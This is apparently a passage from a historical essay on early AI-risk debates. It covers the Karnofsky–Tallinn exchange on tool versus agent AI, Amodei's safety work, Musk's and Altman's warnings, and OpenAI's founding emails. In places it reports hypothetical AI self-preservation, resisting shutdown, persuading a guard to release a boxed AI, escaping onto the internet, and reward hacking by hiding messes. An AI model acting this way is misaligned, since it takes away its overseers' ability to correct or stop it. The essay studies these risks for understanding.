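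The conversation came about because people had been asking Karnofsky whether to donate to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which wanted to work out how to make a superintelligent machine "friendly" before anybody built one. In February, SIAI's staff told GiveWell that Tallinn had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas, had found none, and had become a donor. According to GiveWell's notes, the interviewer replied that a conversation with Tallinn might help to change GiveWell's mind (GiveWell 2011). The record of that conversation, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), consists of a paraphrased transcript, which both men edited, and their emails up to 24 June.

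### Definitions and odds

Karnofsky took a hard takeoff to mean the "overnight development" of a super-powerful, super-intelligent machine. According to Karnofsky's notes, Tallinn defined it on the phone as a takeoff that gives humans no time to react, and said it was very important to prevent one. When Tallinn edited the transcript, he wrote instead that hard takeoffs are dangerous because they are one-way transitions that people can neither correct nor reverse. Karnofsky asked whether he had meant to make the change. Tallinn said the new wording was more precise and offered to restore the point about reaction time, but the published transcript leaves it out.

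The two wordings describe different things. Industrialisation was irreversible but took generations, while a machine that became highly intelligent overnight might stay confined until somebody switched it off. Much of Karnofsky's case concerned machines like the latter, which appear suddenly but do nothing on their own.

Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". He gave the same answer for the chance of a hard takeoff this century, even after allowing for Karnofsky's objections, but didn't explain how he had arrived at this figure. He also gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, which Karnofsky thought not unreasonable. They therefore disagreed little about timelines and argued instead about what kind of machine would arrive and what people would do with it.

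### People and computers together

Karnofsky expected a team of people and computers to surpass human ability in any given field before a computer did so alone. He thought this included the study of intelligence itself, so by the time AGI was close, researchers would have far better tools for thinking about it, and these would make SIAI's work obsolete. For instance, he imagined an AI that could do only philosophy, but at a superhuman level, and that would soon surpass everything SIAI had produced. He compared working on the problem in 2011 to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

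Tallinn accepted that this might happen but said nobody should count on it without a plausible account of how such a team would form. He added that the developers of specialised AI he had met were mostly unaware of the safety problem.

Karnofsky was right about the order of events, since AI systems became useful research assistants well before they could do research alone. But his argument also depends on people using that interval to work on safety, and the tools that help safety researchers also help others build AGI sooner.

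### A tool that only predicts

Karnofsky next argued that a sudden takeoff didn't require a self-improving machine. He pointed out that once people had worked out how to make computers do arithmetic, computers surpassed humans at it practically overnight, and none of them rewrote its own code. If researchers came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, they could program that too. The result would resemble Google Maps, which suggests a route and shows what to expect along it, but doesn't drive the car. In the emails, this machine is called GMAGI, for "Google Maps AGI".

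Karnofsky wrote the program out in a few lines. The machine turns the user's goal into a scoring function *U*. For each possible action *a*, a function *P* predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data *D*. The machine then reports the best action and stops:

a* = the action a for which U(P(a, D)) is highest

Only *P* would have to exceed what people and computers could do in 2011. Karnofsky pictured it as the human method of prediction, running on better hardware and with more data. In 2012 he turned the idea into a general distinction, and *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool and an agent both calculate the best action, but the tool explains it to the user while the agent carries it out.

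Tallinn admitted that he had not considered this possibility, and came back the next day with three scenarios. In the first, the machine cannot predict the effects of changes to its own code and hardware, so it is no more capable than its makers and there is no takeoff. In the second, it can predict those effects better than its makers can and makes the changes, which leads to the classic runaway. In the third, which is what Karnofsky had in mind, the machine could improve itself but doesn't.

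Tallinn thought such a machine would be unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master program" that queries it for the best action, carries that out and repeats. His example was a program that keeps querying which data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. A master program could also request improvements to the machine's own code and install them, which would start the runaway after all. Karnofsky conceded that the addition would probably be easy to write, but he didn't think any reasonable person would be tempted to let Google Maps drive.

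Karnofsky was right that a takeoff can be sudden without any machine rewriting itself, but Tallinn better predicted what developers would do. They have since put language models, which begin as predictors of text, in loops much like his master program, with access to the web and to other software, because a system that acts saves more work than one that gives advice. Tallinn had anticipated this too, arguing that groups with rival machines would be under pressure to cut the time each machine spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it hardly mattered, because whoever switched on the first machine would probably have won already.

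Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about whether prediction was harmless in itself. Tallinn asked what the machine would do with a very hard mathematical question, and how its makers could be sure that it wouldn't seize more computers to answer the question. Karnofsky saw no step in his program that could do so. He said that people work out the consequences of an action without performing it, and that a machine could do the same.

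That is a fair answer for a simple calculation on fixed data, but a useful machine would need more. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer checking a billion a second would take over 3,000 years. The machine therefore needs some way to choose which plans to consider, which Karnofsky's few lines leave out. A commenter on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a forum thread about the exchange, raised another problem. If the machine predicts what will happen after it gives each possible answer, and picks the answer with the best result, it is already acting on the world through its reader. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives the example of a machine that might steer its users towards easy questions.

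### Whether the machine could improve itself

Karnofsky doubted that a GMAGI would necessarily be able to improve its own method of prediction. He argued that humans' method had evolved through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, which a new machine could not repeat. The machine might design all-powerful weapons and cure every disease but still find no better way to predict. In Bostrom's later terms, Karnofsky thought recalcitrance could be very high at this point.

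Tallinn replied that human reasoning is a recent product of evolution and so probably far from the best possible. He said evolution had also worked with poor materials and had selected for the survival of genes rather than for good thinking. A machine with different strengths, such as following extremely long chains of inference, would probably find easy improvements, he argued. By late June Karnofsky gave a substantial probability to either outcome. I think he was right to, as neither man had evidence that could settle the question.

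Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about how people would build AGI. Karnofsky argued that a program can learn chess by trial and error because its makers can simulate the whole game, but nobody can simulate the whole world. He concluded that programmers would have to understand general intelligence before they could build it. Tallinn expected a long, messy software project whose team would use early versions of the AI as extra programmers, since software teams are always short of talent.

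Later developments have favoured Tallinn's view here. Language models learned from human writing, nobody needed a simulated world or a theory of general intelligence to build them, and AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Karnofsky had allowed for some of this. He expected developers to ask a budding AGI for improvements and consider them, and doubted only that they would let it rewrite itself unsupervised.

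### The first person to switch one on

Karnofsky thought his machine would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let other people impose checks, but he never claimed it would be safe in general. It would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the machine running out of control. He thought an unscrupulous owner would immediately ask for superweapons rather than waste time on the machine's self-improvement. With a lead of a week, or perhaps even a day, that person could build an advantage nobody else could overcome.

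Karnofsky is describing the fear of unilateral advantage here, although he was arguing against the usual hard-takeoff story. His scenario still needs very fast change, because a weapon design is useless until somebody builds the weapon, and most owners would struggle even to order the parts in a week. Karnofsky assumed that superhuman advice would turn into physical power almost at once, and Tallinn didn't challenge that assumption. He agreed that misuse was a danger and added that a would-be conqueror might destroy the world by accident, through a bug or a badly worded request.

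### Too many ANDs

On 24 June Tallinn wrote that, as he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a GMAGI, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a more dangerous kind. Tallinn gave this combination less than a 10% chance because of the "too many ANDs" alone, and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Arithmetic supports his objection, since three independent conditions that are each 90% likely have only a 73% chance of all being true, and each would have to be about 99.7% likely for the combination to reach 99%.

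Karnofsky answered that this was not quite his view. He thought specialised AI would most likely overtake SIAI's work before anyone built an AGI, and he saw another strong possibility that "we just have the whole framework wrong". He pointed out that Tallinn's position also depended on several conditions. For SIAI's research to matter, AGI had to arrive before much better research tools did, it had to act on its own and rewrite itself, and its makers had to be able to use a theory of friendliness from decades earlier.

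I think Karnofsky was right about SIAI. The methods labs later used to control language models, such as training them on human judgements of their output, came mostly from machine learning and drew little on SIAI's mathematics. But this only counts against one small institute's research. If Tallinn's odds of a catastrophe were even roughly right, somebody still had good reason to work on the problem.

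### Amodei and the bomb

Amodei spoke only twice in the transcript. He first suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might, within a few years, discover something that changed people's ideas about intelligent systems. Tallinn doubted this, except perhaps in Google's case, and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups instead. Both predictions were fairly accurate. DeepMind fitted Tallinn's description, and Google researchers published the transformer in 2017.

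Tallinn then compared the situation to trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei worried that this whole way of looking at it might be "completely off". He thought SIAI's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people expected, and the steps they took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky was more willing to assume there was a bomb, but he thought that people who knew nothing about bombs had little to offer the bomb squad.

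Tallinn replied that intelligence was obviously explosive, given how much humans had disrupted the planet in 100,000 years, and that anyone who called SIAI's work useless had to prove it. The human example is a good reason to expect powerful AI to change the world, but 100,000 years is much too slow to be a hard takeoff. Tallinn's reply also doesn't address Amodei's worry that acting on a mistaken picture could do harm. Critics have since raised much the same worry about AI labs founded in the name of safety, including Anthropic. Amodei offered no forecast of his own, and his doubt applies equally to anyone who is confident of a slow takeoff.

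Amodei was more specific in October 2013, when he, Karnofsky and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser. SIAI had by then become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually worsening AI disasters that people could plot on a chart, but he expected a "foom". Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would fail first for ordinary reasons, for example because they had learned in a game and misunderstood the real world. Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to work to be safe but can work without being safe. That is true, but Amodei's claim was about how often dangerous systems would fail early, and nobody at the meeting offered evidence on that.

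Amodei did learn a new argument from Yudkowsky about prediction-only AI. Yudkowsky thought people might be able to build an oracle without goals, but that it would take 50 years longer than a friendly AI, because a system with no goals couldn't help design itself. He therefore objected that somebody would build something more dangerous first. Amodei and Steinhardt replied that programmers already had automated tools that helped them without having goals.

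### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016, while at Google, Amodei published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) with five co-authors, including Christiano and Steinhardt. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent agents. They argued that people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, which could make debates needlessly speculative and imprecise.

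Their main example was a robot that cleans offices. It might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a side effect), or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up (reward hacking). It might throw away somebody's phone because it cannot ask about every object (a problem of scalable oversight), put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens (a problem of safe exploration), or use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor (a problem of distributional shift).

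The vase is a small example of the side effects Tallinn worried about. One simple remedy is to penalise the robot in proportion to *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀), the distance between the current and initial states of its surroundings. But the robot would then resist all change, including changes other people made. A better baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot already holding a heavy box. Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence, measured in bits of control over the future. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes would count as only one bit.

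Researchers could study all of this with the machines they already had, whatever they believed about takeoff. The paper also treats Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents as a matter of degree: systems that only make recommendations can usually do limited harm, and the danger rises as systems gain direct control.

This approach suits a slow takeoff, in which researchers can correct their methods between generations of systems. In a fast takeoff, they would have to trust safety methods tested only on much weaker machines, so the methods themselves would face the problem of distributional shift. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2013, when he warned that becoming superintelligent would change many things that no earlier test had covered. Amodei and his co-authors set aside the possibility of a hard takeoff without refuting it.

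### How their views moved

Karnofsky and Amodei, who both later held senior positions at Anthropic, began as sceptics of the standard hard-takeoff story. Amodei remained agnostic about speed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), he said he had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking but wanted researchers to stick for now to the kinds of system they were already building. A year later, by then at OpenAI, he said in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) that no one knew whether a machine would "rocket past human level". He rejected MIRI's view that disaster was the likely outcome, but he saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity. He also feared that a person, organisation or state would misuse a safe one.

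Amodei worried more about timelines. In notes from a talk that same month, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), he says the risk would be much higher if AGI came soon, perhaps just from scaling up existing methods, because researchers would have less time to learn how to give machines complex goals. That would be true even if progress after AGI were gradual.

Karnofsky changed his mind more. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make agents much easier to build than tools, and that deep learning made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. He had also assumed that experts had good arguments against MIRI that they weren't bothering to make, and the reception of *Superintelligence* helped convince him that they had no such arguments.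 He made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year, but his case still didn't rely on a hard takeoff. In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he described "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, however long that takes.

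## Public warnings by Musk and Altman, 2014–2015

Musk and Altman warned a far larger audience about superhuman AI than Karnofsky and Tallinn had reached. Musk made short remarks online, on stage and on the radio, beginning in August 2014. Altman published two blog posts in February and March 2015, and thanked Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and "especially" Dario Amodei for reading the drafts. Both recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014.

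### Musk's warnings

Musk's best-known warning is a Twitter post from the first weekend of August 2014. He recommended Bostrom's book, urged great care with AI and called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprints a second post, in which Musk hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it increasingly probable. (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over to it.) In these posts, Musk wrote about the size of the danger but didn't say when or how suddenly it would come.

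In October 2014, Musk told the writer Walter Isaacson on stage that nobody realised how quickly AI was advancing, as Geier (2014) reports in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*. After this claim about timing, he mentioned takeoff, saying that the effect would be very bad if a machine was "involved in recursive self-improvement" (Good's feedback loop) and had a harmful goal. His example was a spam filter that improves itself until it decides to get rid of spam by getting rid of people. He didn't say how fast the self-improvement would happen.

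Later that month, an audience member at MIT asked Musk whether he planned to work on AI and whether it was nearly ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* has a transcript. Musk guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and said he increasingly favoured regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who summons a demon, sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it. He talked about whether people could control AI at all, but did not answer the question about timing or mention takeoff.

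Musk's only 2014 forecast with a timeframe was one he hadn't meant to publish. In November, a comment by him appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas, and soon disappeared. IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that his spokespeople confirmed he had written it, as an email to the site's founder. According to the copy in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, Musk wrote that progress in general AI was "growing at a pace close to exponential", and that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had any idea how fast it was. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. Because he was writing to one person, the email is probably a better guide to his beliefs than his public remark about the demon.

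Musk's email was about how quickly AI was approaching a dangerous level. He hinted at what would follow only by remarking that the leading companies hoped to stop bad superintelligences from escaping into the internet. The first post in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum discussion that began within a day or so, pointed out that "something seriously dangerous" could mean anything from a stock market crash caused by trading programs to the end of humanity. One reader wondered whether Musk had been talking to Shane Legg, which would make sense, since Musk had invested in DeepMind and Legg thought 2025 the most likely year for AGI. But Legg's forecast allowed for a much longer wait than Musk's "10 years at most." The ten years ended in November 2024 without any disaster on the scale Musk seems to have had in mind.

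Most experts expected a longer wait than Musk did. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance of human-level AI and 2050 for a 50% chance. Musk's outer limit was 2024. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that Zuckerberg had Musk to dinner on 19 November with two of Facebook's leading AI researchers, who tried to change his mind but failed. A few weeks later, Musk phoned one of them, Yann LeCun, to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

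Musk made his clearest statement about takeoff in March 2015, on a radio show hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. In the transcript, StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he imagines a digital superintelligence capable of "rapid recursive self improvement in a non-logarithmic way". Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots* quotes him as saying that if it could reprogram itself to be smarter, around the clock and on millions of computers, "then that's all she wrote". He said people would be like pet Labradors if they were lucky.

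The word "non-logarithmic" limits Musk's warning to a case without the strongly diminishing returns that Legg had thought possible in 2011. Musk gave no reason to expect that a machine would avoid them.

Bill Nye, the show's other scientist, asked what would happen if somebody unplugged the machine. Tyson said the machine wouldn't let them, and Nye thought that sounded solvable. The answer depends largely on how fast the machine advances, since people will switch it off only if they realise in time that they need to.

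### Altman's case for fear

*Machine intelligence, part 1*, which Altman published in February 2015, explained why people should worry about what he called superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI. He had planned to write only about what to do, but people who read his drafts convinced him that he had to explain the reasons for worry first. He avoided the word "artificial" because he thought it suggested something unreal or not very good.

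Altman called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, but were unlikely to kill every human in the universe, as SMI could. He added that most of the other big threats were already widely feared.

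Altman thought a machine that wiped people out would more probably be indifferent to them than evil. It would do so while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to washing one's hands, which people do without any ill will towards the bacteria. He added that a machine trying to preserve itself might be safer with no humans around. He wrote that somebody would probably give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing one day, and that even if nobody did, survival would be a useful step towards many other goals. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

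This argument doesn't depend on speed, because a machine that took thirty years to become superhuman could be just as indifferent. A fast takeoff makes indifference more dangerous because it leaves people no time to notice that the machine's goal is wrong.

Altman thought SMI was "probably still somewhat far away" and that it was hard to hold a strong opinion on whether it would take ten years or a hundred. Computers had gone from Pong to convincing virtual reality in 40 years, but he admitted they had made little progress on learning and creativity, the parts that seemed really hard. Still, he thought human intelligence might come from a small number of algorithms running on a lot of computing power, in which case researchers "could be one algorithm away". Brain researchers had encouraged this idea, as had the fact that chimpanzee brains look much like human ones but can do far less. Altman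 was fairly close. The AI systems of the 2020s rely on a few general methods and enormous amounts of compute, though turning those methods into abilities took years of steadily larger models and many smaller improvements.

Altman's most direct statement on takeoff is that progress "may look relatively slow and then all of a sudden go vertical", so that things could get out of control very quickly. He added in brackets that it might also be more gradual and that "we may barely perceive it happening". That possibility is less reassuring than it sounds, because a slow takeoff helps people only if they notice it and can respond.

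Altman also used self-improvement to explain why the arrival date of AGI was so uncertain, which mixes takeoff with timelines. Self-improvement can make AGI arrive sooner only if machines do a useful share of AI research before they reach human level. They now do, but Altman didn't make that argument.

### The double exponential

Altman thought progress might go vertical because he believed machine intelligence follows "a double exponential function". He wrote that human-written programs and computing power were improving at an exponential rate, and that self-improving software would improve itself at an exponential rate too.

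Two exponentials multiplied together make only another exponential. If computers double in power every year and programs double in efficiency every year, the combination quadruples every year:

2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ

It quadruples every year, so after five years it has grown 1,024-fold. That is very fast, but the rate never changes.

In a true double exponential, the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2^(2ⁿ). Starting from n = 0, the values are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. If n counts years, the quantity doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth.

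To get from the first kind of growth to the second, Altman needed the growth rate itself to rise exponentially. That would happen if self-improving software doubled in ability after a fixed number of rounds of work on itself, and computers got fast enough to fit in twice as many rounds each year as the year before. The software would then double once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on, as in the series above. Altman may have been thinking of something like this, but he didn't write it down. It is a lot to assume, because the thousandth improvement would have to be as easy to find as the first. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance would have to stay constant while optimization power grew rapidly.

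The result is very different if improvements get harder to find. For example, if ability rises with the logarithm of compute, and compute doubles every year, ability goes up by the same amount every year. The same exponential growth in hardware can therefore produce steady or explosive progress, depending on the returns to compute, which Altman didn't discuss.

Steady exponential growth can still look sudden to people who judge machines only against human ability. An AI that doubles in ability every year takes ten years to go from a thousandth of human ability to about human level, and it looks useless for most of that time. In the eleventh year it becomes twice as capable as a person. This may be all that Altman meant by "vertical", but growth at that rate would still leave people time to react.

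At Stanford that October, Musk said that AI appeared to be accelerating (Stanford eCorner, *Elon Musk's Vision for the Future*, 2015). Someone he was arguing with had asked what was on the y-axis. He suggested plotting the forecasts themselves, reasoning that if predicted dates keep moving closer, progress is accelerating. He cited his own forecasts for self-driving cars, which he had thought were ten years away three years before the talk, five years away a year later, and three or less by the time he spoke.

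The first of those forecasts put the arrival of a car that could drive itself anywhere at 2022, the second at 2018, and the third at 2018 or slightly earlier. By Musk's own test, progress had sped up between 2012 and 2013, but hardly any more after that. The test measures the forecaster's confidence at least as much as the technology, and no car could drive itself everywhere in 2018.

### Lanier's objection

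The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already objected to this kind of reasoning in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the piece Musk commented on. Lanier was discussing people who expected science to explain the brain soon because scientific understanding was growing exponentially. He thought it absurd to conclude that you will arrive soon because you are accelerating "if you don't know the basic geography which you're traversing". The same objection applies to Altman's curve, because even if he had its shape right, he had no way of knowing how far along it human-level intelligence lay.

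MIRI agreed with much of this. In its reply to the Edge discussion, it denied that the case for worrying about AI rested on exponential progress. It argued that most parts of AI had no good measure of progress to which anyone could fit any curve. MIRI wanted people to start early because it thought making AGI safe would take several decades, and it expected AGI later than the surveyed scientists did. Altman published his double exponential three months later, although one of his readers worked at MIRI.

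Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered the sceptics on Edge with an example from physics. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that a breakthrough may be close even when nobody knows how far off it is. Lanier was right that acceleration alone cannot give a date, but he couldn't rule out an early one. The example gives less support to a fast takeoff, because physicists didn't get a reactor working until 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea.

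### Altman's proposed rules

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published in March, Altman argued that the US government and all other governments should regulate the development of SMI. He usually thought governments over-regulated technology, but he made an exception when the survival of humanity was at stake. He cited as a precedent the government's classification of SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. He thought regulating SMI would require a new agency because the US government had lost the technology industry's trust.

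Altman expected the first serious dangers to come from people and superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) working together. He therefore thought the rules had to cover deliberate misuse, such as an attack on financial markets or air traffic control, as well as accidents. He made five proposals and admitted that they were not specific enough.

He began by proposing that regulators look around the world for groups that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would also periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. This would give governments some warning of a takeoff if the inspections were frequent enough to keep up with the technology.

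Altman's second proposal was a set of safeguards for projects that had passed a certain checkpoint. They might have to work only on computers with no network connection, submit parts of their code to outside reviewers, and get human intervention before self-improving software could start each new iteration. The human intervention rule is the only one Altman proposed that would directly slow a takeoff. If each iteration made a system 10% better, for example, the system would be about a thousand times better after 73 iterations. That would take about three days at one iteration an hour, but nearly a year and a half if people spent a week checking each one.

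The rule works only if the reviewers understand what they are approving and nobody else skips the check. Altman wasn't very optimistic that these safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors. He wrote that humans would always be the weak link, citing thought experiments in which an AI locked in a box persuades someone to let it out. He thought the safeguards would take a huge amount of research, largely separate from ordinary AI work, and that this research should start at once.

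The third proposal was a set of operating rules for the first SMI. The rules would forbid it to cause humanity any direct or indirect harm. They would also require it to detect any other SMI under development but take no further action, and otherwise to have no effect on the world. Altman said nobody knew how to implement any of this.

The proposal has other problems. Altman described the ban on harm as the zeroth law from Isaac Asimov's robot fiction, but that law also forbids robots from letting humanity come to harm through inaction. A machine that may only detect a dangerous rival would have to break that part of the law. Somebody else would need to act on the warning, and in a fast takeoff they might have only hours, but Altman didn't say who it would be. An SMI with no effect on the world would also be useless to the company that paid for it, so the company would have a strong reason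 to loosen the rules.

Fourth, Altman wanted governments to give plenty of research money to groups that complied, especially those working on safety. Last, he proposed a longer-term plan for living happily alongside SMI, though he thought working it out could wait. His most optimistic idea for it was some kind of merger between people and machines.

Altman expected the rules to work largely through funding, because most venture capital firms and large companies don't want to break major laws. He thought a lone inventor in a garage might build superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), but that a well-funded group of very clever people, probably with some American involvement, was more likely to do so. He also thought American companies were far enough ahead that a little regulation would not erase their lead. But financial pressure works poorly on governments, and Altman expected them to have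 more resources than any private company once they became serious about SMI.

In a footnote, Altman wrote that SMI was probably decades away and suggested estimating the hardware it would need from the brain's 100 trillion synapses, with neurons firing five times a second on average. At one operation per synapse for each firing, the brain performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a twentieth of Legg's 2008 estimate. The fastest supercomputer in 2015 was already about 60 times faster than that. By this crude estimate, the hardware already existed, so any wait of decades had to be for better algorithms. Altman thought that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, was a weak point and probably critical. Language models later made most of their early progress that way. By June 2025, Altman was calling superintelligence "close", as Jackson (2025) reports in *Sam Altman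 Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*.

### What they took from Bostrom

Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject, and his indifference argument is a short version of one of Bostrom's. Bostrom argued that resources, self-improvement and protection from interference are useful for almost any final goal, so machines with very different goals would tend to seek them. A machine built only to calculate digits of pi would have a use for more computers and a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. Altman's double exponential did not come from the book's main argument and was probably his own addition.

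Musk got some of his examples, as well as his reading, from Bostrom's circle. His spam filter example closely resembles an email virus filter that Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, had described in an interview. In Armstrong's version, the program realises that killing everybody would stop viruses.

Musk was interested in AI risk before he recommended Bostrom's book. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, says that he had joined the centre's advisory board several months before the MIT talk. He had also explained his investment in Vicarious, an AI company, as a way to keep an eye on the risks. He put the danger within ten years and gave DeepMind's progress as his reason. This urgency did not come from Bostrom, who, according to MIRI, put more weight on later dates than the leading AI scientists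 did.

In their public warnings, Musk and Altman gave little attention to Bostrom's idea that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Altman wrote that what happened with the first superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) would be very important, and he worried about malicious users, but he didn't warn that a company or a person might use SMI to rule everyone else.

### From regulation to a rival lab

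Altman wrote in March that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". In May, he proposed an AI lab to Musk while the two were also discussing a letter to the government in favour of regulation. They announced OpenAI in December.

Founding a lab was partly consistent with Altman's post, since it was one way to speed up the good guys. But Altman had wanted a public agency to set the rules and governments to fund the groups that followed them. No such agency existed, so the founders decided for themselves that they were the good guys. By adding another well-funded rival, they also made it harder for any lab to slow down, because a lab that stopped for a week to check each round of self-improvement would fall further behind.

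In March Altman had wanted special rules for the first SMI, but by December he was relying on there being many of them. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which he was asked whether OpenAI might empower a villain. Altman answered that many AIs would probably keep the occasional bad actor in check, as most people do now. He said the bad case was a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else".

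Many AIs can restrain one another only if they are roughly equal in strength. Rough equality is plausible in a slow takeoff, when a short lead gives little advantage. But if progress suddenly sped up sharply, as Altman had warned in February that it might, the first system to take off could become far stronger than all the others.

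## The private emails that founded OpenAI, 2015

On 25 May 2015, nearly three months after his second blog post on superhuman machines, Altman emailed Musk. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails transcribes the email from the court record in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether his company, Y Combinator (YC), should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, and if the project worked, its staff would earn as much as people at a successful startup. The lab would also "aggressively support" all regulation.

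Altman was writing about whether AI would come and who would control it. In the published emails from 2015, neither he nor Musk discusses how fast AI would improve once it matched people, although Altman had written in February that progress might suddenly "go vertical".

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is awkward. The United States started building an atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one first, but the German programme turned out to be far behind. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs for four years. Altman wanted to copy the project's recruitment and urgency, but he didn't want AI to end up with a single owner.

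### Five people and a foundation

Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future, which seemed to him the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious how to do that, five people would decide.

The transcript in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* blacks out three of the five proposed governors' names. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) gives them in its summary of Exhibit 5 at the trial. Besides himself and Musk, Altman proposed Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get a salary and shares in YC's startups, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. Somebody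 else would eventually run the team, and the governors would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

Five people are a better check than one, but this plan would still have concentrated a great deal of power. Three votes would have settled any case in which it wasn't obvious how to use an AGI for the good of the world, and those cases are likely to be the most important ones. Altman didn't mention any way for outsiders to remove the five. If the lab created the first general AI, it would at first be the only organisation that had one, so the plan for distributed AI included a period of sole control. How long that period lasted and how much the AI improved during it would matter greatly.

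In the June email, Altman also suggested holding back a public letter in favour of regulation, which he and Musk had been discussing, until the lab was under way. He could then release it as someone who was building AI and had been thinking about what limits the world needed. He expected more people to support the letter once it was out, and was happy to leave Musk's name off. The delay may have been good tactics, but it meant that the call for rules would come from a lab with a stake in those rules. The published emails contain no sign that he released the letter.

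### The second key

By October, Altman was suggesting that Musk begin with a commitment of $100 million and asking whether he could give another $30 million over five years. In the same exchange, Exhibit 7 at the trial, Altman proposed a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. The phrase suggests a missile launch that requires two officers to each turn a key. Altman and Musk would be the board's first members, and they might add three more over the following year. Musk answered that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction.

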